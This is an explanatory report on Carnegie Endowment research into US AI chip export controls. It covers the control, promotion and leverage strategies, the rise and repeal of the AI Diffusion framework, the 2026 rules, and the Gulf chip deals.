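# The Carnegie Technology and International Affairs Program on AI Chip Export Controls and Compute Diplomacy

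## The Carnegie program and three strategies for exporting AI chips

The Technology and International Affairs Program is a research program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Its scholars study artificial intelligence, the information environment, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Since late 2024, a few of them have studied how widely the United States should share the chips that advanced AI depends on, and what it should ask of the countries that want them. These are questions of both trade and security policy. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so each paper reflects only its authors' views.

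Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow, has contributed to most of this work. His frequent co-author Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, from 2023 to 2025 on issues including semiconductors and export controls, according to AI Frontiers' author page, *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. At Carnegie he was therefore judging some rules that the Commerce Department had issued while he worked there. Carnegie Endowment's staff page, *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, now lists him as a former fellow and Noah Tan, who worked on AI supply chains, as a former junior fellow. Teddy Tawil, who studies the economics of AI, is a visiting researcher. Marianne Lu, who wrote Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) with Winter-Levy, is now a fellow at the research institute RAND, according to Lawfare's author page, *Marianne Lu*.

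### Why governments control chips

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run AI models. Compute, the computing power available for AI, depends on the number of chips and the speed of each. Progress in AI also needs data and research ideas, but a government can do little to keep these within its borders because they can travel over a network or in someone's head, and they cannot be recalled. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are similarly hard to contain because they are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

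A chip is a physical object with a maker, a buyer and a delivery address, and it can be in only one country at a time. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, plus the power and cooling to run them, so a large cluster is hard to hide. Analysts can count chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.

Few companies make AI chips, and most are American or come from allied countries. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from another Washington think tank, lists six leading producers of advanced semiconductors: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom in the United States, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Three firms accounted for the whole 2023 market in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. A government with authority over so few sellers can require an export license, which is permission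 from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given buyer, often with conditions. The main way around the controls is diversion, the smuggling or resale of exported chips to a country or user barred from buying them. CSIS cites investigative reports of diversion in bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers.

The Biden administration issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, against China. They covered chips above set levels of processing power and interconnect speed (the rate at which chips exchange data), as well as software and machinery China could use to make its own. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with the interconnect slowed to just under the limit. In October 2023 the administration dropped the interconnect test and brought less powerful chips under the rules. To stop Chinese buyers from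 obtaining chips through third parties, it also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, including the Gulf monarchies and the Central Asian republics. The policy now covered much of the world, and officials had to decide what Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could buy. Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), traced the AI Diffusion framework, the Biden administration's worldwide rule of January 2025 on chips and model weights, back to these 2023 controls.

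### *The AI Export Dilemma*

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published a month before the framework, set out the choices as people in and around the government then saw them. Winter-Levy conducted dozens of interviews over three months with companies, academics and policymakers from across the American political spectrum, and with foreign officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. The interviews appear mostly as remarks from unnamed industry or Emirati sources, so the paper is good evidence of which arguments people were making but weaker evidence of how many people held each one.

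Winter-Levy sorted the arguments into three strategies. Under a strategy of control, the United States keeps advanced chips and models at home and among a small group of close allies. Under a strategy of promotion, it sells its AI technology abroad quickly and widely. (Winter-Levy calls this "diffusion", which readers may confuse with the framework.) Under a strategy of leverage, it grants access to its chips in exchange for security commitments or political concessions.

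He called these "crude, stylized groupings". Policymakers combine them, and a person's position can change with the item being sold. Someone can consistently favor controls on chips and oppose them on software. He saw merit in all three and did not pick one over the others.

### Control

The allies would be the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), probably treaty allies important to the supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would not be included. Licenses would cover GPUs, large computing clusters and the weights of the most capable models. Further rules could bar Americans from helping to develop such technology in certain countries.

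Winter-Levy found the clearest statement of the reasoning in *Situational Awareness*, a long memo that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do the intellectual work that people do, would arrive by 2027. If he is right, and such systems can speed up science, design biological weapons and break into computer networks, then whoever physically holds the machines has the main instrument of national power, and the location of data centers becomes a top security question.

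A data center in a country only partly aligned with the United States is at risk of theft and seizure. A host government with access to the building could copy model weights, training data and algorithmic secrets. Winter-Levy recalled that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, even though the company's data was not stored in Saudi Arabia. Chinese spies would also find it easier to operate in the Gulf than in the United States, because the Gulf states' programs against insider threats lag far behind those of Washington's Western allies. A host government that believed a breakthrough was close might also seize the facility, as Iran seized British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Aschenbrenner asked whether Americans wanted the infrastructure of the next Manhattan Project in the hands of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship".

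The historical parallel is loose because a canal keeps its value under new owners, while a seized cluster would lose access to American support and replacement chips and soon be outclassed by newer hardware. Seizure is worthwhile only if the months just after it are decisive. This argument therefore depends on short AI timelines even more than the argument from theft does, since stolen weights are useful to the thief at any pace of progress.

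A second argument is that exports could make AI development less safe. Competition between the United States and China already gives each side a motive to test less thoroughly. Exporting large clusters and advanced weights could bring more countries into the race, and each new entrant would make it harder for the others to slow down and put safeguards in place. While most of the world's compute stays under American control, American companies and regulators can take precautions without anyone else's agreement. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute was located in the United States in 2025, so the premise of American control still held the year after the 2024 paper.

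Control also has practical problems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defense policy, pointed out that smuggled chips have eroded the American lead over China, and that permitting and regulatory constraints at home threaten the energy supply for large data centers. The energy problem is especially awkward for supporters of control, because keeping the chips in the United States means finding the power to run them there.

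### Promotion

Those who favor promotion think a policy of hoarding would fail and do damage in the process. Chip and equipment makers, venture capital firms and Meta have supported versions of this view, and Winter-Levy granted that some of this support reflects commercial interest. Almost everyone in the camp opposes controls on software, but some accept limited restrictions on hardware.

Their economic case begins with lost markets. American companies may not have a durable advantage, in which case controls that Washington imposes alone will send their customers to foreign rivals and give those rivals the revenue to improve. American controls on commercial satellites may have had this effect on the space industry. For AI, Winter-Levy gave the example of Saudi Arabia, which faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips, increased its joint ventures with Chinese firms such as Alibaba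 and SenseTime, and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the argument more bluntly and applies it to China itself. It accepts a ban on sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military but calls exclusion from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

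The satellite precedent is an imperfect match because buyers can switch only if another country can supply them, and in late 2024 China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own use, let alone for export. Advocates of promotion reply that this shortage will end, so the United States should move quickly. Customers rarely switch cloud computing or AI software suppliers once they have built on one supplier's system, so the first to arrive tends to stay. Inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, can in some cases use fewer cutting-edge chips than training. China might therefore soon offer a government a local data center that is good enough, while the United States offers only a remote connection to servers elsewhere. Some advocates add that AI systems embed cultural and political values, which a country exports along with the systems.

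The most fundamental argument for promotion is that AI may resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Winter-Levy drew it from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who have studied how such technologies affect the balance of power. They argue that the effects have historically been "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". The countries that gained most were those that used a new technology in many industries and trained people to work with it. Having the invention first mattered less. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery from foreigners during the Industrial Revolution, but the main effect was to shrink the market for its own manufacturers. If AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb, a lead of a year or two in chips gives a country very little advantage.

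Promotion has since become official policy, at least in name. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching what the Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* describes as an effort to bolster the United States as the global supplier of AI. That same month, Lu and Winter-Levy complained that American promotion abroad had concentrated on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships", including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and had mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Anton Leicht, now a fellow in the Carnegie program, also supports promotion. His *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* argues that exports can entrench an American-led system and bring frontier AI to countries that would otherwise go without it.

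### Leverage

The third camp would sell, at a price that is not only money. In its narrower form the price is safety and security. Winter-Levy attributed this version to Lennart Heim, then an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who proposed that Washington use export licenses and compute deals to spread safety standards around the world. A country that wanted American chips or model weights might have to do some or all of the following:

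- report AI incidents, and protect model weights with strict cyber and physical security;
- set up a national AI safety institute that works with those of other countries;
- hold its companies to commitments like those of the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of international undertakings on advanced AI;
- make data centers verify who their customers are, and keep a registry showing where the chips are.

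The scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty. International rules on AI have no enforcer, but a license can be enforced by withholding the next shipment from a buyer who breaks its terms. That threat matters because AI chips become outdated quickly. Heim and O'Keefe's scheme would cover only the largest concentrations of compute, the kind needed to develop and deploy the most advanced systems, and exempt small-scale computing. O'Keefe wanted the resulting regulations "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

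Others would ask for much more in return for chips. A government might have to distance itself from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, end military exercises with China, vote with the United States at the United Nations, grant access to bases or stop arming a side in a civil war. These broader demands compete with the narrower ones, because a buyer will concede only so much for a given quantity of chips. A negotiator who uses that leverage to win a UN vote has less left to secure security inspections. Winter-Levy expected the Trump administration to care little about AI safety norms and a lot about making deals, which would favor the broad version.

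Winter-Levy judged that Washington had drifted toward leverage under Biden. It had approved a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that reportedly came with security protocols, and it was considering limits on compute for individual countries. But the Microsoft case also showed that negotiation takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long its licenses took, even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources told him that Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable.

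### Where the camps part

Much of the disagreement is about facts nobody yet knows, including how soon and how abruptly transformative AI will arrive. If a sudden jump is near, delaying a rival even briefly justifies a great deal of lost trade, but if the effects take decades to spread through economies and armies, the lost trade is the larger harm. Events since 2024 have tended to support Aschenbrenner's technical predictions. He predicted that models would master a benchmark of hard science questions within a generation or two, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that it took about 18 months, with one recent model scoring 94.3 percent. That does not refute Ding and Dafoe, whose claim is about how quickly societies absorb a technology once it exists. Models can improve as quickly as Aschenbrenner expected while factories and ministries adopt them as slowly as they adopted electricity.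 The choice of strategy then depends on whether the most important military and scientific uses need broad adoption or only a few large data centers and the people to run them.

The camps also differ on how long the American lead in chips will last, though all can accept that it is temporary. Winter-Levy wrote that forecasts of Chinese capability "must come with wide error bars". Supporters of control want to use the lead while it exists, supporters of leverage want to bargain with it before it shrinks, and supporters of promotion want to turn it into market share. The controls' record so far is mixed. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, which the 2022 controls should have put out of reach. But AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* gives evidence that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth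 of China's chipmaking capability. Leading in chips does not guarantee leading in AI, however. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI further.

Leverage also depends on Washington judging its own bargaining strength correctly. If officials ask for too little, they give away a strategic technology for concessions that will later look trivial, but if they ask for too much, the buyer leaves, perhaps for China, and resents the request. There is reason to doubt that they judge well, because the other side has leverage too. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argued that Chinese export controls on rare earths, minerals that many high-technology products need, scared the Trump administration into a détente over technology.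 With friendly buyers, a subtler risk is giving offense. One of Winter-Levy's industry sources warned that a published GPU allowance for each country would be a "trustometer", an open ranking of how far the United States trusts each government, and would therefore cause offense. A month later, the Biden administration published a rule with caps for most of the world.

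## The AI Diffusion framework: its rules, its repeal and the proposed replacements

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion framework on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Officials had been deciding large chip sales to the Gulf case by case, and the Microsoft–G42 partnership alone had taken months to negotiate, so they wanted a standard procedure for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which revised the rules on chips and added a control on model weights.

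### Tiers, caps and trusted companies

The framework sorted every country into one of three tiers, which Winter-Levy described in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the framework was released. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where most of the new rules applied.

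A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Each company could buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, an allowance intended for research and small-scale commercial use. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) pointed out that most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so the cap would leave room for a good deal of ordinary commerce in most countries.

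Companies could exceed the caps by becoming validated end users, which the Commerce Department approved in advance so that they no longer needed a license for each shipment. A "universal" validated end user had its headquarters in a top-tier country. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were the obvious candidates, and a single approval would let each equip data centers in most of the world. A "national" validated end user had its headquarters in a middle-tier country, as G42 does. It had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security, and give assurances that it would not use the chips for large-scale surveillance or other human rights violations. In return, its imports did not count toward its country's cap, which gave foreign firms a reason to adopt American standards.

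Universal status came with limits on location. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Take a US cloud company with one million H100-equivalents:

- It must keep at least 500,000 at home.
- It may place at most 250,000 outside the top tier.
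- It may place at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it would need at least four of them to use its full 250,000.

The other 250,000 could go to close allies or stay in the United States. Even the 70,000 is more than the ordinary cap for a whole middle-tier country, and several cloud companies could each install that many in the same place. The framework therefore constrained buyers based in the middle tier far more than it did the largest American sellers of computing power. But it also set a size limit, rising each year, that kept even approved companies from building the very largest data centers in much of the world.

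The framework also covered the weights of the most powerful proprietary models, because limits on chips would achieve little if a company could train a model in the United States and then keep a copy on a poorly guarded server abroad. The rules applied above a threshold that no model had reached by January 2025. Companies could not store such weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to firms headquartered in top-tier countries. After a year to adjust, companies would also have to meet security standards wherever they hosted the weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. The threshold would rise automatically as those models improved, since there is little point in guarding a model that is no better than a free one.

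Winter-Levy thought much of the concept was sound, but found the rule long, very complex and full of exceptions that had accumulated as agencies argued over it. The rule would work only if officials could process applications without long delays and if permitting for power and data centers became easier in the United States, where the rule's limits on location pushed construction.

### Would buyers turn to China?

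Nvidia and Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, lobbied hard against the framework. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea." Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also applied the promotion camp's argument about lost markets to the middle tier, saying buyers there would go to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to avoid the paperwork. The dispute did not follow party lines. Some Republicans attacked the rule, while the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the Biden administration to go ahead. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, praised its approach in an article he wrote with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

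The companies' argument depends on China having chips to sell, but in January 2025 it had very few. Winter-Levy reported that Huawei did not appear to have built a single data center outside China with its own advanced chips, and that China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for its own use. Lu and Winter-Levy found the same shortage in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

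Drawing on figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security and the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Institute for Progress later estimated that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025. It put American vendors' output that year at about 11 million, extrapolating from 4.8 million in 2023. On those numbers, the Americans made 14 to 55 times as many chips, and the gap in compute was wider because their chips were also better. If China had exported every AI chip it made in 2025, and each had matched an H100, the exports would have filled the three-year caps of four to sixteen middle-tier countries and left none for Chinese companies.

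The critics have a better case on cheaper systems and on the longer term. Lu and Winter-Levy reported that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are worse than Nvidia's best but good enough for many routine tasks. Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek advertise a ready-made package of hardware and software to buyers in nearly 70 countries. But each machine has only 16 processors, and IFP calculated that one sale to every listed country would use 1,120 chips. A customer buying on that scale would also have been well within the framework's license-free allowance, so the rule would have given it little reason to switch to Chinese suppliers. The caps constrained buyers that wanted tens of thousands of advanced chips, which China could not supply in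 2025.

The framework also caused offense, as one of Winter-Levy's industry sources had predicted in 2024. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top tier, and Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also in the middle tier.

### Four ways to replace it

By May 2025 the Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal the framework, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote an article describing four things it could do next. Phillips-Robins used to work at the Commerce Department, so the article is partly an insider's defense of the rule, although it also lists what they saw as mistakes.

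The administration could try to build an American monopoly by requiring licenses to export advanced chips to any country, including allies, and denying most applications. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this would slow American companies, which need the large supplies of power available in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. They also need data centers near their foreign customers, because some governments require data to stay in the country and distance slows a service. The allies could also retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that chip factories use, and they restrict its sale to China partly at Washington's request. If they relaxed those restrictions, Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly.

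Another option was to repeal the framework without replacing it. Companies would welcome this, and the authors considered a return to the 2024 rules "far from the worst outcome." But those rules covered only the arms-embargoed countries and the groups of countries in the Middle East and Central Asia that the Biden administration had added in 2023, and smugglers had already adapted by operating in Southeast Asia. If Washington now restricted Malaysia and Thailand, the authors expected smuggling to move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, and to force another round of controls. A smuggler needs only one country where a shell company can buy chips without a license, so a list of past trouble spots will always be somewhat out of date. Such lists may still be useful, because each move takes smugglers time and money, though the authors did not estimate how much.

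The administration could also bargain with each country separately, offering chips in return for lower tariffs, higher military spending or a break with China. This suited President Trump's style. The authors wanted hard bargaining with the Gulf states in particular, but doubted that the government had enough staff to negotiate this way everywhere. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each review a license application, vote to deny it or ask for conditions, and a dispute can in theory go to the president. Handling thousands of applications without a general policy, they warned, would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all." Negotiators in a hurry might also settle for too little, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

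Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred to keep the tiers and repair them, mainly because general rules settle most cases in advance and reserve negotiation for the few countries where it matters. They would have moved Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union into the top tier, and kept India in the middle tier with a higher cap. They also wanted Washington to say openly that countries could earn promotion to the top tier, a possibility the framework had not mentioned.

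Their most specific change was to cut the license-free allowance from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year to about 300. The old figure was more than most research projects needed, and it was easy to abuse. Thirty shell companies, each buying its full allowance, could have collected 51,000 chips in a year, more than the three-year cap for a country. At 300 each, they would get 9,000. To keep up with faster chips, the allowance would have doubled every year for three years, reaching 2,400, which is above the level they had criticized. The lower allowance would also have required licenses for many medium-sized purchases, from the same four departments that they considered too stretched for bilateral deals. They did not estimate how many licenses this would add.

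They would also have dropped the 7 percent limit, so that cloud companies could choose their own locations within the overall quarter. They thought the limit added little to the framework's other security requirements. That view is reasonable for theft, which depends on how well a company guards each building, but less convincing for seizure by a host government. Without the limit, the cloud company in the example above could put all 250,000 of its middle-tier chips in one country.

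### Repeal, and what applies now

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three pieces of guidance that the department issued at the same time, on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion, and on China's own advanced chips. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department took the position that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Critics had feared that the framework would drive buyers to Huawei, and buyers who went there now risked trouble with the US government.

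The department promised a replacement but did not produce one for a year and a half. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the old framework remained legally in effect because the department had taken none of the formal steps needed to remove it. GAO also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

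Companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, the department had to explain that a 2023 license requirement remained in force. Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes the guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded most of the framework, including the control on model weights. It also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that they present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting rules, and the commerce secretary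 can add more countries to the list.

The new rule also restricts remote access. Since 2009 the department had held that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," the regulators' measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

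No worldwide system of tiers and caps applies in late 2026. Licenses are required for the arms-embargoed countries, the groups added in 2023, the five countries added in November, and Chinese-owned companies and their large cloud suppliers anywhere. Most buyers elsewhere need no license and have no cap. This is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected in May 2025, when they called it a reasonable short-term response that would move the smuggling problem without solving it. The November list fits their prediction in one respect, because it includes a Latin American country. Its inclusion shows where officials now see a risk, but is weaker evidence than a count of smuggled chips would be.

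### The turn to promotion

While the replacement stalled, the administration put more of its public effort into promoting AI exports. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, applications and cybersecurity for foreign customers. Selected packages get federal financing, faster export licenses and diplomatic help. The Commerce Department asked for comments on the program's design in October 2025 and received 238 (Federal Register 2025).

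Lu and Winter-Levy had published their own plan two days before the order. They wanted Washington to concentrate on a few large emerging markets (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria) and to promote cloud services and models more than chips. Like other advocates of promotion, they expected the first cloud supplier in a country to keep its customers. Nigeria had over 19,000 technology start-ups but no full-scale data center from any of the big American cloud companies.

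In return, they would have limited most of their demands to technology: enforcement of export controls, secure data centers, and removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Demands for a complete break with China would fail in countries where Chinese firms had already built much of the telecommunications network. If the United States insisted on exclusivity, it might have to settle for partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. Lu and Winter-Levy also suggested that whenever a Chinese company releases an open model, American companies should immediately release one as good or slightly better, but think very hard before opening their most advanced systems.

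Financing is the obvious difficulty because Chinese state banks lend more and accept more risk. Lu and Winter-Levy proposed larger budgets and looser rules for the two American agencies that finance projects abroad, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. IFP put the agencies' combined funds at about $305 billion over six years for all kinds of projects, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Public money on that scale can influence a few projects in contested markets, but most spending will follow commercial demand.

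Demand is uncertain in some of the countries that Lu and Winter-Levy chose. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, with support from both governments. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there were too few customers. IFP, which submitted its recommendations to the Commerce Department in December 2025, took this as a reason to offer smaller packages and to judge the program by data centers in use instead of deals signed. Its proposed measures, which come from a longer memo by Tawil and Winter-Levy, include the time from the start of construction to the first customer, the share of capacity in use, and the rate at which customers renew. The department had already missed an October 2025 deadline to invite proposals for the program, which IFP described as months behind schedule.

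IFP also wanted security conditions, modeled on the validated end user program, in any package that gives foreign buyers direct access to large amounts of compute. Suppliers would have to check their customers, keep records of where the chips are and allow inspections. In known smuggling hotspots, the chips would also have to report their location. Where possible, IFP preferred that American companies run the data centers and sell access, because they would lose control of chips they sold abroad but could still cut off a customer who rents access.

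The November 2026 rule has a similar effect. IFP's suggested partners for the Exports Program include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which are now on the list of diversion risks. A Brazilian company needs a license to get its own advanced chips, while an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Brazil without one. Yet IFP found that many governments are wary of depending on American companies for critical systems, and some would rather own the hardware.

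## The Gulf deals and where AI data centers should be built

In April 2024, before Washington made chip agreements with Gulf governments, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The US government was not a party to the deal, but senior officials publicly supported it, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The talks emphasized security commitments and progress that Washington could verify. G42 reportedly made its concessions on China first, and the chip licenses followed slowly.

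### The agreements of May 2025

The Trump administration reversed that order, announcing very large chip sales during the president's Gulf tour in May 2025 before settling many of the terms. According to media reports, the UAE's allowance was the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year, with one fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. G42 and several American partners would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would need the output of about five nuclear power plants. It could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years of the country's whole allowance. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time had about 200,000 high-end chips.

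The first phase, Stargate UAE, brings together G42, OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. Saudi Arabia would get about one gigawatt of AI computing power as part of a $600 billion deal, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips for Humain, a new state-backed company.

Just Security wrote that it was still unknown what security Washington would require, who could use the data centers remotely, and what penalties Washington could impose for violations. Ownership was also unclear. G42 might own the whole campus and rent most of it to American companies, which would increase the risk of the Emirati government taking control of all the chips.

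The first argument for the deals is that Gulf sovereign wealth funds can add a great deal to what American companies already spend on data centers. Supporters spoke of "a trillion-dollar floodgate of capital for AI infrastructure." The Gulf also has energy and governments that can act fast. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put an AI project first, while an American developer may have to satisfy several utilities, a regional grid operator, landowners and local governments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power, and a chip in Abu Dhabi is more useful to an American company than one in Virginia with no electricity. Data centers in the Gulf can also serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

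Supporters also argued that the deals would draw the Gulf away from China. AI chips last only three to five years, so a country that builds its data centers around American ones will need American replacements. China had few AI chips to export in 2025, so this argument was weaker then than it may become. The Gulf states also have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing, and much of the money they promised to invest in the United States comes from selling oil to China. The deals may also do harm at home, because companies that can build in Abu Dhabi have less reason to press for faster permits and more power in the United States.

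### Four tests for a chip deal

In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the deals by the number of chips, who receives them, the security measures, and the concessions won.

They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. That is enough for nuclear weapons modeling or sophisticated intelligence work, but governments can already rent that much computing power remotely, so a limit at that level would do little. With more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years, Saudi or Emirati companies would be on track to build data centers as large as those of the leading AI developers. A single company with more than a million by 2027 could have enough for the largest training cluster in the world. For comparison, the AI Diffusion framework would have let a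 foreign company with strict security reach 320,000.

Whether G42's reported share exceeds these thresholds depends on which chips it buys. One fifth of 500,000 chips a year is 100,000, or 200,000 over two years. If they are H100s, G42 gets half of the 400,000 threshold for concern. If they are GB200s, a newer Nvidia product with about 2.5 times the performance, it gets the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which exceeds the threshold. The reported terms did not specify the chip type, though the plan to fill the campus with B200s suggested the newer generation.

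The authors preferred dividing chips among several competing companies, because a government would find it harder to combine the chips for one huge model. If a few companies received very large shipments, the authors wanted them to be American subsidiaries or joint ventures with American firms, which US officials can hold responsible. The UAE agreement does fairly well by this standard if American companies actually own and run their four fifths.

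Their security conditions were more specific:

- Companies should cut financial ties to China and other adversaries, and remove those countries' equipment.
- Large data centers should follow National Security Agency guidance and meet the standard for federal contractors that handle unclassified data.
- Chinese customers should not use the chips remotely to train advanced models, or for military or intelligence work.
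- Companies should get US permission before moving chips to anyone else, and report regularly on where the chips are.

They would have let Chinese customers keep using these data centers for ordinary purposes, since that keeps the customers dependent on foreign suppliers. They relied mainly on the threat of refusing future licenses to enforce the conditions.

The concession they most wanted from Gulf states was a limit on investment in China's AI and semiconductor industries. They gave little weight to promised investments in the United States, because such totals often include projects already under way. American investors already face limits on investing in those Chinese industries, and billions of dollars from sovereign wealth funds could speed up Chinese progress. Washington could also seek the broader political concessions that some advocates of leverage favored.

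### From licenses to license-free access

Approvals began well below the announced pace. By November 2025, six months after the tour, the Commerce Department had approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the company's reported annual allowance. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, like the GB200. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, the total is about 87,500 H100-equivalents, still within the range that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered manageable.

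In July 2026 the department allowed the main buyers in the UAE to receive advanced chips without a license. These are the UAE government, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets no limit on the number of chips. Other Emirati companies still need a license, and Saudi Arabia received no similar treatment.

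The list of recipients is closer to what the Carnegie program wanted, since most are American. Approval for G42 and Core42 will expire on April 6, 2027 unless the department acts, and both are expected either to become US companies by then or to apply again. That deadline preserves some American leverage over them. But the rule sets no cybersecurity standard for the data centers and requires no regular reports on where the chips are, so any such conditions would have to come from the May 2025 agreement. The department can still remove a company from the list, but it can no longer use a series of license applications to check on the buyer.

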